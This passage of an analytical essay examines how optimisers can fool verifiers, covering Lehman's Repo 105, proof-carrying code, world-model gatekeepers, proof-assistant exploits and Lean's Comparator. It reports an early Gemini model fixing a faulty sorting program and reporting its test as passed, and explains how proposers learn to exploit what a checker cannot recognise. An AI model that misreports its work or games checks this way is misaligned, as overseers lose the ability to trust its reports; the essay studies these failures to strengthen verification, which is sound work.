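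| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Working papers by Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, usually treated a change of 0.1 in this ratio as material.

Soon after SFAS 140 took effect in September 2000, staff from several Lehman divisions met to assess how the firm could use the standard to manage its balance sheet, and they spent months on the design. The standard also required a true sale in law, which firms normally demonstrate with a lawyer's opinion. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would give this opinion, so it obtained one under English law from Linklaters in London. Its American units then passed their securities through its London subsidiary. The opinion did not mention the American accounting standard. Lehman needed an opinion from only one jurisdiction, even if lawyers in many others would have refused to give it.

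The volume rose when Lehman was under more pressure to pass. It generally stayed between $20 billion and $25 billion until 2007, when investors began to demand lower leverage from investment banks, and then roughly doubled. It also peaked when Lehman had to report. It dropped from $49.1 billion at the end of February 2008 to $12.75 billion two weeks later, then rose to more than $50 billion by the end of May.

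Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo with the same securities, although one executive called the difference negligible. Some witnesses mentioned the short-term funding it provided but acknowledged that the main goal was to meet balance-sheet targets. In February 2008, a manager who needed another $2 billion of reductions, through Repo 105 or outright sales, wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it."

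Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140. If it did, Lehman had chosen a permitted classification for the result it gave, much as a proposer chooses a favourable bridge; otherwise, classifying the transactions as sales was a false bridge. He thought the answer did not affect whether Lehman had misled investors, and he found enough evidence to support legal claims that it had, though this was not a finding of liability. Lehman had not disclosed the practice, and its published accounts stated that it treated repos as loans. An Ernst & Young partner was more lenient, describing the removal of the assets from the balance sheet as a consequence of the accounting rules rather than a motive for the transactions.

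This is one case, involving people who knew what they were doing, so it cannot show how often such searches succeed. Lehman also changed the transaction as well as the wording, handing over an extra $3 of securities for every $100 it borrowed. On Lehman's reading, that small change was enough to turn a loan into a sale.

### How the accounting standard changed

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting standards, changed the test in April 2011. Accounting Today's *FASB Changes Rules for Lehman-like Repo Agreements* linked the decision to Lehman, while the board cited doubts that market participants had raised during the financial crisis. FASB's *Transfers and Servicing (Topic 860)* (2011) deleted the condition about being able to pay for a replacement and the 98% guidance. Under the remaining conditions, a firm keeps control if it agrees, at the time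 of the transfer, to buy back the same or substantially the same assets at a fixed or determinable price before they mature. The change applied to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2011.

If FASB had instead moved the threshold so that anything above 90% was a loan, a firm could have handed over $112 of securities for $100 and recorded a sale again. Deleting the condition removed the quantity that Lehman had adjusted from the test. FASB reasoned that the collateral a firm receives provides no direct or relevant information about its control of the assets it has transferred, so the old test had not been measuring control.

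The deleted condition had affected investment funds as well as Lehman. The funds used it to record as sales some "mortgage dollar rolls", a related kind of agreement over mortgage securities. Managers complained that deleting it would affect the performance measures that investors look at, and the board replied that this effect would be appropriate.

The new test covered only agreements to buy an asset back before it matured, so a repo that ended on the day the asset matured could still count as a sale. Mondaq's *proposed accounting standards update for repurchase agreement accounting* describes a later plan, open for comment until March 2013, to record both kinds of repo as secured borrowing. The board ended the separate treatment in June 2014 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2014), about thirteen years after Lehman started its programme.

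The 2014 update also required firms to disclose transactions that were economically similar to repos and left the firm with substantially all of the exposure to the asset's returns. This seems a better way to handle unknown variants than another ban, because nobody has to list them in advance. However, it relies on a judgement of economic substance that a simple checker could not make (*Handling harms that the vocabulary cannot express*).

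### Learning the rule behind the patches

Armstrong's answer to the vase problem is to have the robot treat the patches as examples. After being told not to break white, blue or red vases, it should infer that it should not break any vases. He hopes that this kind of inference could go much further, so that a system given patches such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings" would work out that it should not imprison small children. He leaves open whether people could supply enough patches, and whether a system could learn from them rather than learn to manipulate the human. Another commenter thinks the problem is exaggerated, because a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break everything else.

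The child probably shares the grandfather's idea of what is worth keeping, but a proposer selected for approval can learn from the same refusals either to avoid breaking vases or to avoid descriptions in which the checker can recognise a broken vase. Both lessons fit every patch. They differ when breaking a vase would save time and the proposer has a description that hides it, because the second lesson then gets the faster plan approved. Selection will therefore tend to favour the second lesson, and each new patch gives the proposer more information about what the checker can recognise.

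The idea works better if the verifier's designers do the learning. A verifier whose rule covers all vases will refuse the red one the first time, so its owners need far fewer patches. This helps against similar acts, but not when the bridge translates the vase as packaging, because a rule about vases, however general, then doesn't apply.

### Proposers that have learned the concept

A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* makes a more optimistic argument. Neural networks that recognise images generalise well to new examples. They tend to fit fairly smooth, simple functions, and a concept with a loophole is more complicated than the same concept without one. A system that learned its restrictions this way would therefore be unlikely to learn loopholes. If it were also unsure of its exact reward, any act close to a heavily penalised one would have a low expected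 reward. The commenter does not know whether this would hold for systems with practically unlimited capacity and optimisation power.

A reply in the same discussion points out that the argument works only when the unwanted concept is the more complicated one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest theory that fits the evidence may be "reward comes from the button", which is the wrong lesson. This problem is worse for a proposer that must satisfy a verifier. Because the verifier is simple, "what the verifier accepts" may be a short program, while "what does no harm" is probably very complicated, so a preference for simple concepts would favour the wrong one.

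Like the 300 random bridges, good performance on new images is evidence of how a concept behaves on typical cases, whereas a search for approval looks for unusual ones.

A proposer might learn the right concept and act on it. It would then have no incentive to exploit the edges, and it would not be adversarial in the sense used here unless something else selected its proposals for approval, as the engineers' manager did. But the designer would have to know in advance that the proposer had learned the right concept and would act on it, and would then have much less need for a verifier.

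### Proposers that search less

If strong search causes the problem, a weaker search should reduce it, and simple arithmetic partly supports this. If the verifier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each description of a harmful plan, a proposer that stops after five attempts gets the plan approved about 5% of the time, compared with 63% for one that makes 100. A weak proposer may also never think of the more elaborate harmful plans, but it will miss good plans too.

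Making a capable system search weakly, and keeping it that way, is harder. One suggestion is a goal that the system can fully satisfy, such as a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Yudkowsky answers that an agent maximising its expected score would still go to extremes, for instance by building more agents to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. A different design accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room also meets that standard, so the agent will do it if any earlier stage of its reasoning happens to rank that plan first. In his example, that stage is the part that suggests plans, and its only aim is to save disk space.

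A verifier's verdict is already a goal of this kind, because a plan either passes or fails and gains nothing by passing more convincingly. The figures of 63% and 99% are for a proposer with the least demanding stopping rule, which is to stop at the first acceptance. The important quantity is the number of refusals it discards before then.

Yudkowsky regards limited optimisation, in which no stage of a system's reasoning pushes towards an extreme, as an open problem. Some designers would rather restrict the system to a list of approved kinds of plan, which raises the question of who decides whether a new plan belongs on the list (*Handling harms that the vocabulary cannot express*). A designer who relies on limiting the number of attempts has to apply the limit to everyone who can discard a rejected description.

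## Checking the act itself and treating descriptions as hints

If a verifier judges descriptions, the proposer can search through many of them for one that gets a harmful plan approved. A designer can rule out most of these by having the verifier examine the act and work out the relevant facts itself. The proposer may still explain the plan, but the explanation is only a hint for finding a proof, and a wrong explanation leaves the verifier without one. Designers have to decide whether the verifier judges the act or the description before they set any other requirement on the translation, because that decision determines whether the proposer's translation affects the verdict.

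Computer scientists worked out the approach in the 1990s for one kind of act, which is running a program that a stranger wrote.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted the kernel of an operating system (its core, which can reach all of the computer's memory) to run programs from untrusted users. In their method, proof-carrying code, the kernel is the verifier and the user is the proposer. They call the two the code consumer and the code producer, and the method has four steps:

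1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. This includes a generator, which turns any program into a logical formula, and the axioms and rules that a proof may use. It also includes a precondition, which lists what the consumer guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The producer sends the machine code with a proof. If the code contains loops, the producer adds an annotation to each one, stating something that holds on every pass.
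3. The consumer runs its own generator on the code it has received. If the resulting formula is true, the code never breaks the policy.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the consumer runs the code without any further checks.

The producer also runs the generator to find out what it has to prove, but the consumer never relies on the producer's copy of the formula.

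In Necula and Lee's worked example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has two words, a tag and some data. A user's program may read both words of its own entry but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The example program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data when the tag is not zero. The generator works through the code from last instruction to first and collects a condition for every use of memory. The resulting formula requires that both words are readable and that, if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable. The precondition guarantees exactly this, so the proof is short. The checker, about five pages of C code, validated the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

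These steps don't depend on what the producer calls the program or says it is for. If the producer changes the code after writing the proof, the formula will almost certainly change too, and the old proof will no longer match it. If the producer changes both the code and the proof, and the proof is still valid, the new code is also safe.

### Why a false annotation cannot get unsafe code approved

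The generator cannot follow a loop through every possible pass, so it needs the producer's annotation. This is the only place where the formula includes a statement by the producer. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the generator adds the annotation to the list of things to be proved.

Suppose a policy allows programs to read only words 0 to 9 of memory, and a producer submits this program:

1. Set i to 0.
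2. Read word i.
3. Add 1 to i.
4. If i is at most 9, go back to line 2.
5. Stop.

The producer attaches an annotation to line 2, "i is between 0 and 9". If I(i) stands for whatever the annotation says about i, the generator asks for a proof of three statements, the last two for every i:

- I(0)
- If I(i), then 0 ≤ i ≤ 9.
- If I(i) and i + 1 ≤ 9, then I(i + 1).

The first is that the annotation holds when the program reaches the loop, the second is that it guarantees the read is permitted, and the third is that it still holds if the loop repeats. All three are true here and easy to prove.

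Now suppose the producer wants to read words 10 and 11, which belong to someone else, and changes the 9 in line 4 to 11. The third statement then begins "If I(i) and i + 1 ≤ 11". The producer can try different annotations, with these results:

| Annotation on line 2 | Program that stops after word 9 | Program that stops after word 11 |
|---|---|---|
| i is between 0 and 9 | Proof exists | No proof: the pass after i = 9 has i = 10 |
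| i is between 0 and 11 | No proof: the annotation allows i = 10 | No proof: the annotation allows i = 10 |
| i is 0 | No proof: the second pass has i = 1 | No proof: the second pass has i = 1 |

No other annotation would help, because the three statements cannot all be true for the altered program. The first statement gives I(0), and the third then gives I(1), I(2) and so on up to I(10), since 10 is less than 11. But the second statement says that I(i) holds only if i is at most 9.

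This argument does not depend on the annotation's content, so the producer gains nothing by writing it in new concepts. A bad annotation can get a safe program rejected, as the middle column shows, but it cannot get an unsafe one approved. Necula proves more generally that if a program has a valid proof and starts in a state that meets the precondition, it reads only permitted memory and, if it finishes, ends in a state that meets the policy's final condition.

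The charity's budget checker included the proposer's £0 in its sum. Under this design, the proposer would have to prove the £0 from the contract, which it could not do for a contract with a claim on day 20.

This arrangement puts the burden on the producer, because even a safe program is refused if it comes without a proof. Necula and Lee had to write loop annotations by hand for a checksum routine of 39 instructions, and they considered this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. The method already worked well for simple programs without loops. They tested it on four network traffic filters of 8 to 47 instructions each. Checking each proof took about 1 to 2.5 milliseconds, and the filters then ran about ten times faster than filters run and checked by an interpreter.

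### Foundational proof-carrying code

The argument about the loop holds only if the generator produces the right formula and the axioms are true. Necula admits that he chose the axioms for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as he needed them. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that the generator in one commercial system had 23,000 lines of C, and a bug anywhere in it could make the consumer check a proof of the wrong formula. Such systems also had built-in rules about data types, for instance that a value of type "pair" is the address of two values stored side by side. People had checked the soundness of these rules on paper but not by machine.

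Appel removes both the generator and the type rules from the trusted part. He describes the computer directly in a general-purpose logic. A state consists of the contents r of the registers and the contents m of the memory, and a step relation ↦ says which state follows which. The definition of an "add" instruction, for example, says that one register receives the sum of two others while every other register and the whole memory stay as they were. The definition of a "load" instruction includes the condition that the policy allows the program to read the address. If a program tries to load from a forbidden address, the state has no successor. Safety then means that the program never reaches such a state:

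(r, m) is safe if, for every (r′, m′) reachable from (r, m), there is some (r″, m″) with (r′, m′) ↦ (r″, m″).

The producer must prove that the program itself, written into the theorem as a sequence of numbers, starts in a safe state wherever the consumer loads it in memory. The consumer still has to trust the logic, the proof checker, the safety policy and the description of the processor's instructions. That description took about 1,600 lines for a large subset of the Sparc instructions. It need not cover every instruction, because an omitted instruction has no successor state and so counts as illegal.

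This version also gives the producer more freedom. The producer can introduce any concept, including a new type system, if it defines the concept from the foundations of mathematics and proves every property it uses. The new concepts appear in the middle of the proof, but the final theorem mentions only registers, memory and steps (*Requiring a definition that can replace each new term*).

The proofs are much harder to write, though. By 2001, Appel and his colleagues had about 30,000 lines of proof and still could not handle data records whose contents change. One promising definition required a set of types to be larger than itself, which delayed them for more than a year. Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* credits a 2010 paper with combining all the pieces.

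### What the abstract machine leaves out

Even the foundational version proves something only about a mathematical description of a processor, while the program runs on a physical one. Necula and Lee reasonably left the pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts out of their description, because a complete one would have been extremely complex and therefore hard to trust.

In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, Vanegue (2014) argues that an attacker can exploit whatever the description omits. A "weird machine" is computation that a program performs even though the specification doesn't include it and the program's proof is valid. Vanegue finds openings for such computation in the policy, the memory model, the machine abstraction and the logic. For example, one memory model he examines cannot represent a 31-bit field, so it cannot account for what happens when a program converts such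 a field to an ordinary 32-bit number. He considers the foundational version of proof-carrying code more resistant because its definitions also state what each instruction leaves unchanged, but he does not consider it immune.

Vanegue also points out that two different programs can satisfy the same proof, which he calls proof aliasing. This is harmless in itself, and Necula and Lee intended it because they wanted to accept every program that obeys the policy. It does harm when the programs differ in an important way that the description omits. The consumer then has to give both the same verdict, for the same reason that the charity's checker could not tell a claim on day 31 from doing nothing. Vanegue considers a system in which each proof fits exactly one program, but he rejects it as too strict because two programs that behave identically would need different proofs. A realistic system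 would let programs share a proof if they agree on "certain properties of interest", but somebody would still have to list those properties.

He recommends combining proofs with safeguards such as cryptographic signatures. A signature can show that nobody has altered the code since a known party released it. But Necula and Lee had already objected that an unsafe program is as easy to sign as a safe one. A signature also seems to help least when the known party is the untrusted proposer.

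Vanegue's paper leaves a full definition and worked example of weird machines to future work. It gives a convincing reason to expect gaps but doesn't estimate how often attackers could use them. How much a gap matters also depends on the policy. A kernel designer who only wants to prevent memory from being overwritten can probably ignore timing, but one who wants to keep a password secret may not be able to, because a program's running time can depend on the data it handles.

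### A trusted model in place of the processor manual

Code is unusually easy to check because the consumer has all of it and the manufacturer's manual defines what each instruction does. A contract, a medicine or a change to a power grid has no such manual. The charity can read every word of a contract, but how much it pays also depends on the supplier and the bank.

For acts of this kind, a trusted model of the world, M, has to replace the instruction definitions. Let c be the act in its concrete form, such as the exact text the charity will sign or the exact commands a controller will send to a machine. M derives the effects of c, and the verifier computes S(M(c)) instead of S(B(p)). Fallenstein and Soares likewise defined the function EU to take the action itself as input.

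*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) turns this into a general proposal. An AI system counts as "guaranteed safe" if a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets a safety specification according to a world model. The model should cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also over-approximate, which means including everything that could really happen and possibly more (*Requiring the translation to match what the plan does*). How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system, so it need not describe the whole world.

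The difficulty is obtaining M. If the proposer writes it, M is just another bridge, and the proposer can choose one that makes its plans look harmless. Necula and Lee faced a similar problem when they considered letting producers propose their own safety policies. In their solution, the consumer accepts a new policy only after establishing that it implies some basic notion of safety. This works because the policy and the basic notion of safety are both formulas, and one formula can provably imply another. But establishing that a model matches the world requires observation and cannot be done by proof.

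Appel's rule, under which a checker refuses any instruction that is not on its list, doesn't work for effects either. A checker can't recognise an effect that its model lacks, because the model predicts that nothing happens.

One option is to learn the model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that people can also analyse formally, and cites work that makes it possible to measure the error introduced by simplifying the world. That measurement would be useful, but if it is an average over situations the system has met, it has the same weakness as testing a verifier on random bridges. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe to use. Errors in what the system observes, remembers or predicts can lead to unsafe decisions, and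 can persist when the model is updated.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. The programme began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and logistics under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies each action before letting it through.

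The plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the agency had cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces that the programme has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It says events have falsified one of the programme's hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, judges in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA is now backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI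 can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure.

These reasons do not include world models proving impossible to build. Still, the programme has moved its demonstrations towards software and hardware, where engineers can write down what each component does, so it will probably provide less evidence about models of people, markets or living things. The first-round projects on physical systems are continuing. One of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, involved interviewing more than 80 professionals and building a library of mathematical models of their processes, which gives some idea of how much human work M requires for a single industry.

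Dalrymple argues for the approach on the grounds that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to fool than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is an advantage over the reference cases that the human simulator in the vault example could pass. But the proof covers only the cases in the model, and an AI system that could no longer fool the checker would have more reason to look for acts that the model gets wrong. Ammann accepts that trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI systems produce more of the proofs. She wants tools that help people audit these by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare the model with incoming observations while a system runs. In the charity's case, a monitor could notice an unexpected payment on day 20, but the money would already have gone.

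### False bridges and the remaining failures

Checking the act stops false bridges if two assumptions hold. The model must correctly derive the relevant effects of every act the proposer might choose, including strange ones, and the agent must carry out the same act that was checked. Proof-carrying code meets the second assumption easily, because the consumer runs the same code that it gave to its generator. Other settings require more care, and Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, since a proof is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell which system it covers. If the charity's checker examines a draft and the supplier then sends a revised contract for signature, the proof does not cover the contract that the charity signs.

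With both assumptions in place, the checker refuses the standby with a certain claim on day 20, whatever the proposer calls the arrangement.

The standby with a 10% chance of a claim is harder. The model can derive the 10%, but the specification takes only amounts, so someone must still choose between the expected amount and the maximum. If the designers choose the measure when they build the model, the proposer can't pick whichever one gets its plan approved. But it can still pick plans to suit the measure, and this standby would pass if the measure were the expected amount (*Deciding between translations that all fit the known cases*).

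A claim on day 31 still gets through, even if the model predicts it, because the specification has no term for it. If the model is imperfect, the verifier also misses any effect the model omits, even when the specification has a term for that effect.

Even an accurate model may not express its results in the verifier's vocabulary. Appel's description of the processor and his safety policy both refer to registers and addresses, so nobody has to translate between them. In the vault example, even a verifier that trusted the predictor completely would need a rule for translating positions into statements about diamonds, and would depend on whoever supplied that rule.

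## Letting the checker write the claim to be proved

Even when a verifier examines the act itself, someone must write the claim to be proved about it. In proof-carrying code, the consumer's own generator writes the claim. Where nobody has such a generator, the proposer may supply both the claim and its proof, and even a valid proof then establishes only what the proposer chose to claim.

The best-tested examples come from proof assistants, programs in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A small core called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel is sound, any statement it accepts follows from the axioms and definitions, but the statement may not mean what its reader thinks.

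### The Kepler conjecture

Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Tom Hales announced a proof in 1998, but after five years its referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. So he started Flyspeck, a project to write the proof in a form a computer could check. The project took about 20 person-years and finished in 2014. The main part of the proof alone takes about 1.3 billion basic logical steps.

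Mark Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), asked how an outsider could know what Flyspeck had proved. The final theorem of the main part is, in effect,

import_tame_classification and the_nonlinear_inequalities imply the_kepler_conjecture.

The first two names stand for results the team established separately by computer. To the kernel, "the_kepler_conjecture" is only a label for a formula. If the team had attached it to "1 = 1", the theorem would look the same and the proof would be trivial. A reader therefore has to look up the definition, then the definitions of the terms in it, and so on. A mistake anywhere in that chain would mean the project had not proved what it claimed.

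Adams tells auditors to assume malicious intent instead of arguing that an innocent mistake is unlikely. To make the point, he secretly altered a fragment of a Flyspeck proof that he had printed earlier in his paper, so that the proof assistant HOL Light accepted a false statement. He then challenged readers to work out how.

### Definitions and assumptions that make a claim worthless

Suppose the charity's purchasing program submits the contract under which the supplier will certainly claim £50,000 on day 20, together with this:

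- Definition: the exposure of a contract is the money the charity pays on signing it.
- Theorem: the exposure of this contract is at most £10,000.

The theorem is true because the charity pays nothing on signing. But a trustee who reads "exposure" in its ordinary sense will conclude that the charity is safe. The definition has the same effect as a false bridge, even though every step of the proof is correct.

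An assumption can do the same. Consider the theorem "If the charity signs this contract on day 0, it will pay at most £10,000." The charity always signs on day 1, so the condition never holds and the theorem is true of every contract. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by people who work on formal verification, gives a more realistic case. Someone who translates Python programs into a proof assistant might prove that the translation preserves the programs' behaviour, but only by assuming that the programs finish running. The essay warns that this assumption could make the proof basically useless.

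The prover can also change the object the claim is about. The essay's contributors gave an early version of Google's Gemini model a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. The model corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that the test had passed. In another of the essay's examples, the proof assistant ACL2 accepts a proof that 1 + 1 = 3 because code marked as trusted has changed the meaning of "plus".

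### Formulas that look like other formulas

A reader can also misread a statement whose definitions are all sound, because people see the kernel's internal data only as text produced by another part of the program, the printer. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) starts from the position that a person needs some experience of understanding before a machine's proof can support a belief. That understanding has to come through the printed text.

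Adams made HOL Light print this theorem, in which "?" means "there is" and "!" means "for every":

?x. !y. y = x

The theorem appears to mean that some number x is equal to every number y, so that only one number exists. HOL Light had actually proved the harmless statement that some x equals a variable that Adams had named "!y. y". This is true of any variable, since x can be the variable itself.

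HOL Light also left out the types of variables when it printed a theorem. "Any two things are equal" is true for a type with only one member, but on the screen it would look the same as the false general statement.

Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, named this kind of failure after Pollack. A system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back every formula that it prints. Let print(φ) be the text the system displays for a formula φ, and parse(t) the formula it reads from a text t. The condition is then

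parse(print(φ)) = φ for every φ.

Adams's theorem fails this test. If a user types the printed text back in, HOL Light parses it as the false statement about all numbers, not the formula it proved. According to Adams, Wiedijk found examples in Isabelle, Coq and Mizar too, so the four main systems that mathematicians used for large proofs at the time all had the problem.

### Printing true as false

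Adams wanted a stronger condition. In a reply to Ken Kubota, the developer of a proof system called R0, he pointed out that a system could print "true" as "false", and "false" as "true", and make the same swap when it reads text back in. It would pass Wiedijk's test. Let s be the operation that exchanges the two words in a text, so that doing it twice restores the original, s(s(t)) = t. The altered system has print′(φ) = s(print(φ)) and parse′(t) = parse(s(t)), which gives

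parse′(print′(φ)) = parse(s(s(print(φ)))) = parse(print(φ)) = φ.

The two errors cancel, but the reader sees only the printed text and so reads the opposite of what the system proved. Adams calls the missing property faithfulness, which requires the printed text to show the formula accurately.

Kubota built a working example in R0. He removed the names T (true) and F (false), then gave the name F to the formula for truth. R0 then displayed that formula as "F". The trick needs a special option that lets users delete definitions, and R0 blocks it in its standard mode. He notes that Wiedijk and Adams both examined these systems as a malicious user would. He thinks full protection against such a user is probably possible only in the less interactive systems.

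A machine can test for Pollack-consistency, at least on samples, by printing formulas and reading them back. It can't test for faithfulness this way, because the printer and the parser both belong to the system being tested. Someone has to compare the printed text with an outside standard, such as a published definition of the notation. The vault's human simulator passed its tests for a similar reason, since its answers matched everything its examiners could check.

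### New terms stay inside the proof

The verifier can avoid most of these problems by writing the claim itself, using only terms from its own library. The prover may invent any concepts but may use them only inside the proof.

The charity's checker would issue the claim "the payments under this contract total at most £10,000". Suppose the proposer still wants to use its idea of exposure. It now has to prove two things:

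1. The total payments are at most the exposure.
2. The exposure is at most £10,000.

If exposure means money paid on signing, it is £0, so the second statement is true and the first is false, because £50,000 is more than £0. If exposure means the largest possible payment, the first is true and the second is false. No definition makes both true for this contract, because together they imply that the charity pays at most £10,000, and it will pay £50,000. For a safe contract with dozens of conditional clauses, though, a good definition of exposure might make the proof much shorter. The trustees don't have to understand the definition, or even know that it exists.

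This argument holds only if the proposer's definitions are real definitions that add no assumptions (*Requiring a definition that can replace each new term*).

Flyspeck already worked roughly this way. Hales divided the main text into about 700 lemmas, fixed what each had to state, and offered a cash bounty for a proof of each. He accepted any proof script that proved the required statement and added no axioms. About ten contributors succeeded. The method was vulnerable because a script was an ordinary program running alongside the checker. Adams points out that nothing in HOL Light stopped a script from replacing the printer, or even the kernel, with a bogus one.

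When the checker writes the claim, the proposer also can't search through different wordings of it. The proposer can still search through plans and proofs, but in a sound system it will never find a valid proof of a false claim. For this reason, one commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. The commenter will still make mistakes, but hopefully random ones rather than ones selected to let a bad proof through.

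People can make many random mistakes, though, and claims about real systems are long. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a program that controls a nuclear reactor. A claim about the program alone is fairly short, but the reactor's safety also depends on the compiler, the chip and how the temperature changes. Each of these makes the claim longer, until reviewing it may be as hard as reviewing the program. A designer can leave such details unspecified and require a proof that holds whatever they are, but some goals depend on them.

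### Comparator

The organisation behind Lean, a proof assistant now popular with AI developers, has built a tool that enforces the rule. Lean's *Comparator* was written for AIMO, a series of competitions for AI systems in mathematics, where entrants have an obvious motive to fool the judge. The user writes a file called Challenge, which contains the theorem with a placeholder instead of a proof. The other party supplies a file called Solution, which repeats the theorem and proves it. Comparator then does the following:

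1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result.
2. It checks that the theorem in Solution is the same as the one in Challenge, and so is every definition that the theorem uses.
3. It checks that the proof relies only on axioms that the user has permitted.
4. It runs Solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through a second kernel as well.

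Comparator compares definitions because Solution could otherwise contain the same theorem, word for word, with one of the words defined differently, as in the proof that 1 + 1 = 3. Solution may contain any number of other definitions, which Comparator doesn't compare with anything because the theorem doesn't mention them.

The list of permitted axioms stops a prover from assuming the result. It also limits the damage from faults elsewhere in the system. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits found that Lean's two ways of evaluating an expression could disagree. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used the resulting contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days. Trail of Bits advised anyone who receives an outside proof to follow Lean's guidance on validating it, and showed how to list the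 axioms a theorem depends on.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the sandbox works and at least one of the kernels used is correct. The user must also trust everything that Challenge imports, and must not have compiled Solution earlier outside the sandbox, because Solution could then have rewritten Challenge to state an easier theorem. An older tool, *SafeVerify*, also compares a target file with a submitted one. The maintainers of PutnamBench, a benchmark of competition mathematics, have used it to check some entries.

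Comparator can't check whether Challenge states the right theorem. If the user asks an AI system to write Challenge, or copies the statement from a finished Solution, the proposer has chosen the claim, and somebody has to read that claim as suspiciously as Adams read Flyspeck.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems and, in October 2026, published 722 of the model's manuscripts. It grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results and supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 22%, as verified in Lean. The percentages differ at least partly because one family can contain several manuscripts.

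Neither figure shows how many of the Lean statements match the results announced in the manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* noted at the time of the release that nobody had independently verified the claims, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. Techno-Science reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A kernel would reject a proof that depended on such an error. But if the sign error were in the theorem or one of its definitions, the kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

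Formal proofs leave the reader much less to check. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists twelve main results, with the name of each Lean statement and the axioms behind it. Someone who wanted to check the translation had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gave their review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun. The work needed to check twelve statements depends on the terms they use. Many mathematicians have already examined and used the definitions in Lean's main library, Mathlib, but a definition the model has just written has had no such scrutiny.

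For a well-known open problem, a mathematician can write Challenge without looking at the model's work, and Comparator can then check whether the model has proved it. This seems the best available check on such a release, and it requires no trust in OpenAI or its model. This check is harder to apply when the model also chose the problem, because there is then no independent statement to compare with.

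There is much less evidence about how often AI systems prove the wrong thing. The sorting program and the Python translation show that it can happen, but not how often. The rate would depend on what developers reward. If a system were trained on a kernel's approval and could write its own statements, training would reward it for choosing statements that are easy to prove.

### When the claim needs the new concept

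The remedy works only if the verifier can state its goal in terms it already has. Some goals leave part of the statement for the prover to fill in. Lean calls these gaps definition holes, and its example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The user wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, and so asks for a definition of Answer and a proof of

the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if Answer holds.

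The user expects Answer to be either "true" or "false". But the prover can define Answer as "the Riemann hypothesis", and the theorem then says only that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which is trivial to prove. Comparator would accept this because, for a definition hole, it can confirm only that the definition's name and type match, that the proof uses permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. It cannot confirm that the definition answers the question, so Lean's instructions require a further check, possibly by a person.

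The company Axiom has the same difficulty with its checking tool, *verify_proof*. Someone who asks for the value of a complicated sum wants a simple formula, but a prover can reply with the sum itself. The tool doesn't test the form of an answer because, according to Axiom, what counts as a "closed-form solution" is ambiguous and perhaps a philosophical question.

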